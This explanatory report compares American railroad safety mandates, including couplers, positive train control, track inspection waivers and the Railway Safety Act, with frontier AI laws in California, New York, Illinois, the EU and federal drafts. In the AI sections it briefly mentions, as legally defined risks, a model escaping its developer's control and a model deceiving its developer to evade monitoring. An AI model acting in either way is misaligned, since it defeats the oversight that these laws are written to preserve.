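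A speed limit is a reasonable safety measure, since slower trains stop sooner and hit with less force. But a single missed signal could still cause a disaster below 80 miles an hour, and the threshold did not change as equipment became cheaper. The FRA reviewed it in the early 1980s and found no compelling reason to raise or lower it. Firms can stay just below any numerical trigger, including the compute thresholds in some AI laws.

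### Chatsworth and the 2008 act

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. In 1970, after a head-on collision in Darien, Connecticut, it first recommended studying automatic control, and it repeated the advice for decades. In 2004 the FRA reported to Congress that a modern system would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth. The agency predicted that the technology would become more affordable.

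On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. Investigators believed the engineer had missed the signal while sending text messages. The line had no automatic stop, speed control or cab signals, reportedly in part because freight locomotives using the same track would have needed the equipment too. A bill requiring modern train control was already before Congress, and the president signed it on October 16, less than five weeks after the crash.

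The Rail Safety Improvement Act required positive train control (PTC) by December 31, 2015. It defined PTC by four kinds of accident that the system must prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering a work zone without permission
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position

This was a performance requirement, and Congress named no device. It did require interoperability, meaning that a train must remain under control as it passes from one railroad's track to another's. The act was also technology-forcing. As GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) explains, some components existed in 2008, but nobody had designed or tested them to work together as PTC.

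The large freight railroads chose a system called I-ETMS. A computer on the locomotive finds the train's position by satellite and receives information by radio about signals, switches and speed limits ahead. It warns the engineer when the train needs to slow down, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not respond in time. At Chatsworth, such a system could have stopped the train before the red signal. Between Boston and Washington, Amtrak uses a different system, which finds the train's position from transponders fixed to the track.

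### Twelve years to comply

GAO interviewed 29 railroads in 2015. Only five expected to have PTC working on their own track by the deadline. Twenty expected to be one to five years late, and three could not give a date. Freight companies had spent about $6 billion by then, according to ISHN's *Railroads get delay on safety system* (2015).

Many of the delays came from the need to make more than 20 major components work together. Railroads were still waiting for a finished version of the I-ETMS central server, which only two suppliers were making. Small railroads had trouble getting suppliers to return their calls. One tested its system and found thousands of defects. A large freight railroad had to decide which of the 260 other companies that ran trains on its track would need equipment.

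The government caused some of the delay. PTC needs radio frequencies, and more than half of commuter railroads had not obtained theirs by April 2015. Freight railroads had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the environmental and historical reviews that the Federal Communications Commission required. In 2013 the commission asked them to stop building while it worked out a faster review, and railroads told GAO they lost at least a year. The FRA had 13 technical specialists to help the whole industry, and one railroad's safety plan could exceed 5,000 pages.

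In autumn 2015, freight and commuter railroads warned that they might shut down rather than break the law. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had installed all the hardware and acquired their radio frequencies by then. As with couplers in the 1890s, the authorities could not enforce a deadline that nearly the whole industry was going to miss. But each railroad could meet the conditions for the extra two years without waiting for its neighbors.

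| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 13,110 freight locomotives fully or partly equipped, 9,936 to go |
| June 2018 | PTC in operation on 66 percent of required freight route miles |
| End of 2018 | Four railroads have finished work on their own track |
| March 2019 | 38 of 227 pairs of host and tenant railroads are interoperable |
| December 29, 2020 | PTC in operation on all 57,536 required route miles |

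The June 2018 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service, the end-of-2018 figure from GAO, and the count of pairs from Progressive Railroading. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced completion two days before the final deadline.

Interoperability took the longest. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2019) found that nearly all railroads planned to finish only in the last quarter of 2020. GAO reported that at the end of 2019, more than three-quarters of the 42 railroads then covered had reached advanced testing or had PTC working on their own track, but had not finished. Luczak's *100% PTC* counts 41 railroads at completion: the seven largest freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five smaller lines.

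Four of the five railroads that expected to meet the 2015 deadline were not installing I-ETMS, and one of them cited this as a reason for its progress. A rule that required each railroad to protect only its own trains, as the 1922 order did, would probably have produced working systems sooner. But it would also have left tenant railroads' locomotives either unprotected or carrying several sets of equipment.

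Fatal accidents continued on lines where PTC was not yet working. In May 2015, an Amtrak train entered a 50-mile-an-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles an hour, and eight passengers died. Two more fatal accidents, in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018, happened on lines where PTC was still being installed.

### What it cost and what it prevents

The FRA's own estimates were unfavorable from the start. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) reports them for the first 20 years, with future amounts discounted at two rates.

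| | 3 percent a year | 7 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Benefits | $674 million | $440 million |
| Costs for each dollar of benefit | About $20 | About $22 |

The FRA expected PTC to prevent about $90 million in accident losses a year. It expected maintenance to cost $820 million a year, according to Progressive Railroading's *FRA releases final PTC implementation rule* (2010). If both estimates were right, maintenance alone would cost about nine times what the system saved in accident losses.

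The FRA's figure for the cost of installation also rose, from $5.5 billion in 2010, as reported by Progressive Railroading, to about $14 billion by 2018. The real increase may be smaller, because the Congressional Research Service reads the FRA's 2009 analysis as putting the initial equipment at more than $10 billion. Running costs have been manageable so far, at least for commuter railroads. GAO's *Positive Train Control Costs* (2024) found that most of the commuter railroads with estimates had spent a small portion of their operating budgets on PTC in 2022, though they expected that spending to rise.

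The benefits are small because PTC can prevent only a small share of railroad deaths. Of the 7,695 people who died in railroad accidents in the ten years to February 2016, 58 percent were trespassers and 37 percent died at road crossings. The NTSB estimated that PTC could have prevented 140 accidents and nearly 300 deaths since 1970, or between six and seven deaths a year. When the ICC issued its first order, collisions were killing about 270 people a year. The 2008 act required far more expensive equipment to reduce the danger that remained.

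An average of past accidents can miss rare disasters, as the dispute over oil trains showed. In 2005 a train ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. The crash released chlorine gas, which killed nine people and forced 5,400 from their homes for two weeks. The same accident in a large city could have killed many more. Even so, the expected benefits of train control would have to be about twenty times larger to match the FRA's cost estimate.

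No one knows precisely how many accidents PTC has prevented since 2020. The NTSB's count averages about three preventable accidents a year before the system was complete, so if none happened on equipped lines over about five years, that would be good evidence that PTC works. Counting the times PTC has stopped a train would overstate the benefit, because many of the engineers would have noticed the danger or passed the signal without hitting anything.

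### Whether the deadline was worth it

Railroads would almost certainly not have built a national PTC system by 2020 without the act. The industry had worked on radio-based train control since 1983, and two early systems were technical successes, but their developers judged them too expensive to install nationwide. A study by the consultants Oliver Wyman estimated the business benefits of PTC at no more than $413 million over 20 years. The AAR, which promoted the study, had a reason to welcome a low figure, but the railroads' own decisions are consistent with it.

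Unlike couplers, PTC would have left most railroads poorer even after everyone had installed it, so the mandate had to force them to pay for other people's safety. That can be the right policy if the benefits are large enough. The Mercatus Center complains that the congressional hearings and committee reports on the act did not analyze alternatives or compare costs with benefits. Congress did have the FRA's 2004 analysis, which was unfavorable, and passed the act weeks after a disaster.

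Cheaper equipment might have prevented some of the same accidents. The Congressional Research Service notes that Metrolink had not fully installed older signal technology that could have reduced the risk at Chatsworth. In December 2013 a Metro-North train entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve in the Bronx at 82 miles an hour, and four passengers died. That line had an older system that prevented collisions but did not enforce speed limits on curves. Other commuter railroads had versions that would have slowed the train. The FRA ordered Metro-North to add speed control without waiting for PTC. GAO's 2013 review, *Positive Train Control*, urged Congress to let the FRA approve alternative technologies that could perform many of the same functions.

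The deadline also affected which kind of PTC the railroads built. Most added it on top of their existing signals. A fuller design, communications-based train control, tracks every train continuously and sends instructions from a central computer. It can fit more trains on a line and save fuel, which would have earned railroads some return. According to the Congressional Research Service, no American railroad was installing it under the mandate in 2018, because it cost more and the deadlines were hard to meet. New York City's subway and Philadelphia's transit agency had adopted it separately.

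A railroad could have met the act's four requirements with the fuller system, so the act's wording is not to blame for the choice of the simpler one. A railroad can also still replace its present system if the FRA certifies the new design. It is unclear whether railroads would have chosen the fuller system if they had had more time, since they had passed over radio-based control for 25 years before the act. The simpler system was already cheaper, and the deadline probably made railroads more likely to choose it.

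The larger obstacle to change is the equipment already in use. By 2015 the industry had finished 27 of the 34 technical standards that let one railroad's locomotives work on another's track, and railroads have since built these standards into thousands of locomotives and trackside radios. A railroad can improve its own central computer without asking anyone, but a new way of sending messages to trains would have to work with the locomotives of every other railroad that uses its track.

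## Designs and methods that rules made hard to change

Some old designs covered by a rule, such as the radio messages of positive train control, would be just as hard to change without it. A rule is holding equipment or methods in place if a single railroad could change them as soon as the rule was repealed. If that railroad would still have to wait for every other railroad to change, the obstacle is the equipment already in use across the industry.

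### The coupler since 1900

The couplers on American freight cars still have an outline that descends from the one the Master Car Builders' Association (MCB) adopted in 1888. Even if the coupler law were repealed, a railroad could not practically switch to a different outline, because its cars would no longer connect with the roughly 1.6 million others in North America. The Supreme Court's 1904 ruling that couplers must be interchangeable gives the outline some legal weight, but the railroads' own interchange rules would keep it in use without that ruling.

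Makers have improved the coupler a good deal within that limit, and each new type could couple with those already in service. In 1913 an MCB committee and five manufacturers set out to replace the many makes with a single design, and the manufacturers agreed to share their patents. The type D coupler of 1916 had interchangeable parts, and a revised outline soon made couplers less likely to jackknife when cars pushed against each other. The stronger type E followed in the early 1930s, with a knuckle 11 inches deep instead of 9. Passenger cars later received a version that removes nearly all the slack. Tank cars carrying hazardous materials now have shelves above and below the coupler head, which help keep it from slipping free in a derailment and puncturing the next car.

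Coupling also became much safer. Savage puts the death rate from coupling and uncoupling in 1996 at 2.5 per 100,000 train crew members, compared with 70 per 100,000 trainmen in 1908. Better couplers explain only part of that fall, since railroads also do less switching now.

The shared coupler outline has no passage for air, so after two cars couple, a worker still has to step between them and join the brake hoses by hand. A coupler that also connected the air would need a new face, and its owner would gain nothing until other cars had the same one. No law prohibited such a coupler. If the ICC had granted the unions' 1929 request for automatic connections, the order might have ended this lock-in much as the 1893 deadline ended the link and pin. But the benefit would have been smaller, because crews normally join the hoses while the cars are standing still.

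Federal rules are much tighter on smaller fittings. Savage quotes pages of them, which give the minimum thickness of a step in fractions of an inch, the diameter of the hand-brake wheel and the size of its chain. A builder could change most of these on a single car without affecting how it couples or brakes with others, so here the rule itself keeps the design from changing. There is a good reason to fix the position of handholds. The Supreme Court noted in 1917 that trainmen worked "always in haste, and often in darkness and storm", and someone reaching for a handhold needs to find it in the same place on every car. Its position is in effect an interface standard between the car and the worker, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the thickness of a chain.

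### Europe and Japan

Outside the former Soviet Union, European governments never set a deadline for fitting automatic couplers to freight wagons. Most wagons there still have a hook, a heavy link with a screw in the middle, and a pair of buffers at each end. A worker steps between two wagons, lifts the link over the opposite hook, turns the screw to draw the wagons together, and then connects the brake hose.

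European railways have known for decades that automatic couplers are better than the screw coupling. The Soviet Union began fitting them in the 1930s and finished in 1957. Germany has built its freight wagons with room for an automatic coupler since 1976, but European railways never made the joint changeover, largely because of the cost of converting everyone's wagons. European technical rules now specify the screw coupling for wagons that travel freely between countries, which reinforces a standard that was already hard to change because so many wagons used it.

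Japan changed its couplers within days. The government owned most of the main lines by 1925, so one organization could plan the change for nearly the whole network. Its workers hung the new American-type couplers beneath the cars in advance. On July 17 that year they replaced the old couplers across Honshu, the main island, and three days later they did the same on Kyushu. The state railway would both pay for the change and gain from it, so it did not need the threat of a fine.

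European railways are trying again with the digital automatic coupler, which would join the wagons, the air pipe, a power supply and a data line in one movement. In 2021 a joint program of railways, wagon owners and manufacturers chose a common coupler head, based on a type already used on many passenger trains. Early estimates put the cost of converting nearly half a million wagons and their locomotives at roughly €6 billion to €9 billion, and planners at first hoped to finish around 2030. By 2025 the program was still preparing trial trains for commercial service, and neither the European Union nor its member states had committed the money for a full conversion or made one compulsory. Wagon owners would pay for most of the couplers, but the companies that run the trains would get much of the savings in labor.

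It is hard to blame the 1893 Act for the age of the American coupler, because European railways had no mandate and stayed locked into an older and more dangerous device. They may eventually get a better coupler than America's by waiting, but their workers have spent more than a century stepping between wagons to couple them.

### Inspecting track by eye

Track inspection is much closer to a true case of rules making a method hard to change, because a railroad can run a measuring car over its own line without any other company's help. American railroads had no federal track standards until 1971. The FRA then divided track into classes, each with a speed limit and physical requirements. For example, freight trains may run at 60 miles an hour on class 4 track, which needs at least 12 crossties in every 39 feet, but at only 10 miles an hour on class 1 track, which needs five. The FRA also required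 inspectors to examine most main track by eye twice a week.

Savage argues that the standards favor visual inspection because they are based on counting visible things such as spikes. A limit on how far a rail may move sideways under load would have let machines do more of the inspection. He adds that the existing wording suits unions that want to preserve jobs.

A track geometry car measures the distance between the rails, their level and their alignment as it runs over them. Newer versions do this without a crew, often in an ordinary freight train. Crawford (2022), a Republican member of the House, reminded the FRA in a letter that it had encouraged the technology through its own inspection program for over thirty years. The 1971 rule never prohibited such cars, but a railroad that bought them still had to pay for the same number of visual inspections.

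In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let each of the largest railroads test geometry cars together with fewer visual inspections. The agency gave BNSF a waiver in January 2021 to continue on more routes, but refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and ended the remaining tests (FRA, 2025). It also turned down BNSF's request to expand further, but a federal appeals court threw out that refusal (House Transportation Committee, 2023). A working group of the agency's safety advisory committee met 11 times to discuss the results and closed in March 2024 without agreement (FRA, 2025). FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* blames the delay on the agency's deference to unions and its failure to meet its own deadlines.

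The test data are weaker than either side suggests. The railroads say that safety improved in tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern even when visual inspections fell from twice a week to twice a month, according to North State Journal's *Railroads to reduce inspections, rely on technology to spot track problems* (2025). The FRA concluded only that the tests showed "potential safety benefits" from automated measurement. Several railroads had never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could not show whether doing so was safe. The railroads' main evidence was a fall in geometry defects, the kind the machines detect, and more frequent measurement should reduce those whatever happens to other defects.

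The track workers' union objects that automated inspection can detect only 26 percent of track defects and that the other 74 percent need a human inspector, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). These percentages do not measure how much of the danger each group of defects causes. But union inspectors also told the FRA that experienced people were especially valuable at switches, and the agency's waiver does not require geometry tests on crossovers or diverging routes. The union wants more automated testing in addition to the current visual inspections.

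In April 2025 the AAR asked for a general waiver. Larsen and Titus (2025), two House Democrats, urged the government to refuse, objecting to the long gaps between inspections and the time allowed for repairs. Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2025) supported the technology but warned against relying on it too much. On December 5 the FRA granted part of the request.

| | Existing rule | Railroads' request | Waiver |
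|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections by eye on most main track | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry tests | Not required on most track | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to deal with a geometry defect | At once | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with a severe geometry defect | At once | 48 hours | At once |

A railroad would make about 104 visual inspections of a line each year under the existing rule, 52 under the waiver and 24 under the request. The waiver's time limits start when a qualified employee confirms a defect, not when the machine records it. A railroad can deal with the defect by slowing trains until it makes the repair.

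The waiver adds a performance requirement to the reduced schedule. On each group of lines, a railroad must have no more than 2 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 severe ones. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to two visual inspections a week on that group until the figures improve. The limits don't cover defects that the machines cannot detect. However, railroads must also report every derailment on these lines within 24 hours, and the FRA can suspend the waiver. Monthly reports let the agency compare results across railroads. The waiver lasts five years, and the FRA will consider further reductions after the first year.

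Railroads have been slow to use the waiver. Norfolk Southern's took effect near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on August 2, 2026, but by late October the company had not reduced visual inspections in that region, according to the Altoona Mirror. Four trains had derailed just west of the city that year, two of them after the waiver took effect. The World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026) reported that CSX planned to make fewer inspections. The site is openly partisan and opposed the plan as a way to cut jobs. The Federal Railroad Administration warned in its letter that a railroad that keeps inspecting twice a week produces no evidence that once a week is enough.

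The rule is therefore the main reason that railroads still inspect most track twice a week. The Long Island Rail Road has instead combined weekly visual inspections with quarterly geometry tests under an FRA waiver that dates from the 1970s. The FRA made exceptions for half a century but left the general rule unchanged, without settling whether it was right.

Savage gives a clearer case of a rule that stayed in force after evidence contradicted it. In 1974 the FRA required railroads to scrap wheels with a certain pattern of discoloration, which engineers took as a sign of heat damage. It tightened the limit in 1980, which cost railroads $100 million a year. In 1982 the railroads sawed wheels apart and reported that discoloration was unrelated to heat damage. They asked for a waiver that year, and the agency granted it in 1995. No railroad had to wait for another's equipment to change, so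 the installed base did not contribute to the delay.

### The strength of passenger cars

In 1999 the FRA required the body of an ordinary passenger car to withstand a load of 800,000 pounds on its ends without permanent damage. The figure came from American industry practice that was about half a century old. European standards require only about 450,000 pounds for a locomotive-hauled coach and about 340,000 for a car in a fixed trainset.

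This is a performance requirement in form, since it names no material or shape. A laboratory can test a car body by pressing on it in a frame and checking whether it bends. But resistance to a steady load is only a rough measure of how well a car protects passengers in a crash. A stiff car protects people well until the force exceeds its strength, when the occupied part may collapse. Newer designs have end sections that crush in a controlled way and absorb the energy before it reaches the seats. Such a car could protect its passengers as well as a stiffer one and still fail the test.

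American railroads therefore could not simply buy a train that already ran in Europe or Asia. A foreign maker had to redesign the body, usually making it heavier, and spread the expense over a small order. Amtrak's first Acela trains used French high-speed technology but weighed far more than the related French trains. Some agencies obtained waivers instead. In 2012 the FRA let a commuter line in Denton County, Texas, run lighter Swiss-designed trains on the same track as conventional ones.

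By 2011 the FRA and its advisers had worked out another way to judge such trains, and railroads used it through waivers until the agency made it a general rule in November 2018. A maker can now show that the occupied space would survive a collision with a conventional train at 20 or 25 miles an hour, depending on the type of train. The body must still pass a strength test, but the maker can apply the load where crash forces would enter the structure. It can also choose a higher load and accept some permanent bending. California's Caltrain began running Swiss-designed double-deck electric trains in 2024.

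The old rule had evidently kept some designs out, since railroads bought them once the FRA offered another way to comply. There were other obstacles too. Many passenger trains share track with heavy freight trains, so a light car has to be able to survive a collision with one regardless of the rule. Federal funding conditions also favor trains assembled in the United States, so many foreign makers still need an American factory.

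Exceptions also carry risks. The FRA had allowed older Spanish-designed trains in the Pacific Northwest to keep running although they did not meet the 800,000-pound requirement. One of them derailed in Washington State in December 2017, killing three passengers. The NTSB concluded that this type of train posed an unnecessary risk in a crash. The accident does not show that a stiffer body would have saved anyone, because the NTSB's concern was largely with connections and wheel assemblies that broke loose. Those failures are a reason for regulators to examine the whole train before excusing it from one test.

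### Economic deregulation and safety

Critics of such rules also claim that safety rules in general have done little since 1980, and that freeing railroads to set their own prices did much more. During the 1960s and 1970s, federal control of rates and routes left many railroads too poor to maintain their track. The Staggers Act of 1980 deregulated most rates and made it easier for railroads to drop unprofitable services.

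*The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, by Ellig and McLaughlin of the Mercatus Center, compared the two kinds of regulation from 1975 to 2013. Mercatus is a market-oriented institution whose researchers often criticize regulation. Accidents on the major freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, although the distance traveled doubled. The study attributes about 89 percent of the fall in the accident rate to the Staggers Act. It found that safety rules helped mainly before 1980, when railroads had less money and less reason to maintain their lines. Afterward, railroads could keep more of the gain from avoiding accidents, and they ran more trains that stayed together for a whole trip, which reduced dangerous switching.

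The study measured regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the federal rulebook. This makes a large body of rules comparable over time, but a "must" about the size of a brake chain counts as much as one about engineers working drunk. The count also misses changes in enforcement. All the railroads were deregulated at the same time, so the study had no similar group that stayed under the old system.

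Savage finds the causes harder to separate. Accidents caused by bad track, per mile of network, rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978, then fell to a quarter of that peak by the mid-1990s. Government inspections increased sharply from 1978, when the accident rate began to fall. Spending on track did not begin its large increase until 1982, and from the early 1980s spending and inspections rose together. Savage disagrees with the FRA that its contribution was "obvious". He accepts that higher spending was the immediate cause of the improvement in the 1980s, but leaves open how much of that spending inspectors prompted.

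His evidence against the inspectors is firmer for freight cars and locomotives. Accidents due to faulty equipment fell by two-thirds between 1981 and the mid-1990s, while inspections became only slightly more frequent. In a 1994 campaign, FRA inspectors found defects on 10.4 percent of 16,088 cars. More than half of the defective cars had violations involving safety appliances such as steps and handholds, which have little to do with derailments. Only 2.9 percent of the cars inspected had brake defects.

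Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, would judge a safety rule by whether it addresses a real market failure, sets the standard at the right level and obtains compliance at the lowest cost. This test could justify more regulation than the Mercatus result might suggest. A railroad pays for its own broken track and delayed trains, so deregulation gave it stronger reasons to prevent ordinary derailments, but it may pay much less of the cost when a derailment poisons a town. Savage credits the AAR's senior economist with the initial impetus for his book and received part of the funding from the U.S. Department of Transportation.

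### The Railway Safety Act

On February 3, 2023, a wheel bearing overheated and failed on a Norfolk Southern train in East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 carrying hazardous materials, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Days later, officials had crews release and burn toxic chemicals from five tank cars, which sent a dark cloud over the town.

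Trackside detectors had measured the bearing's temperature three times in the last 30 miles. It was 38 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than the surrounding air at the first detector, 103 degrees at the second and 253 degrees at the third, where the alarm came too late. The last two detectors were about 20 miles apart. No federal rule governed the spacing of these detectors or the temperature at which a crew had to stop.

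Senators introduced the Railway Safety Act the next month. A committee approved it in May 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. The version introduced in February 2026 would set federal standards for detectors, require two-person crews on the largest freight railroads and speed up the replacement of older tank cars. It would also expand inspections, increase fines and apply stricter rules to more trains carrying hazardous materials.

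The case for detector standards is that the company chose the detectors' spacing and alarm temperature, while the town bore much of the danger. After the accident, the largest railroads installed about 1,000 more detectors and lowered their alarm temperatures, but a company can reverse voluntary measures when attention fades. News and Sentinel's *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026), an editorial from a West Virginia newspaper, dismisses the industry's assurances as worthless.

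Stout (2026) argues against the bill in *The Wrong Track*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics. The center generally favors light regulation and takes money from companies, including firms on both sides of the issues it covers. Stout argues that the railroads' response shows liability and reputation already give them strong reasons to act. A detector standard would also lock in 2026 technology. A study for Minnesota's legislature found 16 types of trackside detector in use in North America and others still in trials. A slow rulemaking could finish after the best choice had changed.

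Track inspection lends this warning some support. If a law gave credit only for heat detectors, railroads would have less reason to install acoustic devices that can detect a failing bearing before it gets hot. But Congress could avoid much of the problem by allowing any system that catches failing bearings equally well. The FRA took a similar approach to passenger cars in 2018. Stout also says that the positive train control mandate locked in a technical specification, although that law did not name a device.

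His cost argument is weaker. He supposes that the bill would cost $10 billion, a figure taken from positive train control, and calculates that it would have to prevent about 80,000 average accidents or nearly 4,000 severe ones to pay for itself. He values a severe derailment at $2.6 million, counting only property damage. Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million, about 230 times as much, to settle a single class action over East Palestine. The Minnesota study did find that new detectors would cost more than they saved at every spacing tested. However, it examined smaller railroads, whose lines usually carry less traffic than the main lines of a company like Norfolk Southern.

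The crew requirement has less evidence behind it. In 2019 the FRA said it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It required two people on most trains in 2024 anyway, and Stout says the agency offered no new statistics. A divided federal appeals court upheld the rule as reasonably justified, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. Putting the requirement in a statute would make it harder to revise if better evidence or safer automation arrived.

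Stout also sees a conflict between the bill and President Trump's order to cut regulation, but the administration wants the bill. In July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to attach it to a highway bill, as Ogozalek and Marquette report in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (2026). Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees responsible, leaned against adding it to a temporary extension of the existing highway law. Congress passed an extension by early September to allow more time to negotiate, according to Jeans-Gail's *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup* (2026). The Railway Safety Act had not passed as of October, more than three and a half years after the derailment.

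## Laws that make AI developers publish, report and be audited

An inspector could check most railroad safety appliances by looking at a train, whereas the first laws on frontier AI deal mainly with documents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) require large developers to write down how they assess and limit severe risks, follow what they wrote, and report serious incidents. None of these duties specifies a training method or a particular safeguard.

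In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared six state bills with European and voluntary frameworks and found that the strictest proposals had failed, while those close to existing company practice had become law. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 1047's successor, SB 53, as "very light-touch".

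### What the states require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

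Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

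The framework must cover ten topics, including the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. This is a process requirement, because the law lists the topics and the company decides what to write about them. But the company must then comply with its own framework, so it can impose other kinds of requirement on itself. A promise to keep its weights on a certain kind of hardware would be a design requirement, and a promise to withhold any model that scores above a set level on a weapons test would be a performance requirement.

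New York and Illinois copied most of California's requirements. Illinois is the third state to use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, set out in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also makes large developers register with the state's financial regulator and pay for the program. They must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, a phrase the California law doesn't include. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit.

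The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban. The ban gave no way to measure an unreasonable risk, but it was closer to a performance requirement than anything now in the three state laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
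|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Sent to the regulator, with a public summary where necessary |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
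| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No, but the code usually calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Incidents, audits and fines

The three states define a reportable incident in the same narrow way. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Thieves could therefore steal a developer's most dangerous model, and the developer would have no duty under these clauses to report it until somebody was hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, even if no harm results, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

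California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. All three states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The reports are confidential, but the public will see anonymized summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

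The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. California and New York have no equivalent clause, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the auditor only has to decide whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and nobody has to decide whether that framework is good enough.

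A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, since a company must have earned over $500 million to count as large. The penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties but can't be fined under those clauses for neglecting them. The 1893 Act's fine was small too, but it applied to every unlawful car, and injured workers could also sue more easily. The New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no new right to sue over violations, although existing liability law still applies.

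### The European rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Testing and reporting are process requirements. The duties to mitigate risks and protect the model concern results, but an inspector has no way to measure "adequate", so these duties are principles rather than performance requirements.

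A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet the Act's requirements. A signatory writes a safety framework, sets its own limits for acceptable risk and justifies them to the European Commission's AI Office. It must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

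CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law. For example, they cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The European fines are also much larger. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion.

### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require similar documents and incident reports nationally, and would block states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that parts of the draft repeat SB 53 almost word for word.

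The draft's main addition is the power to write regulations. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work. Bullock, who researches AI law, thinks this makes the draft the best federal proposal so far, but he opposes it as written because it would override too many state laws in exchange.

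On July 23 Obernolte and others introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. The largest companies, perhaps five of them, would also have to hire a licensed organization to assess their risks continuously. Developers would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports.

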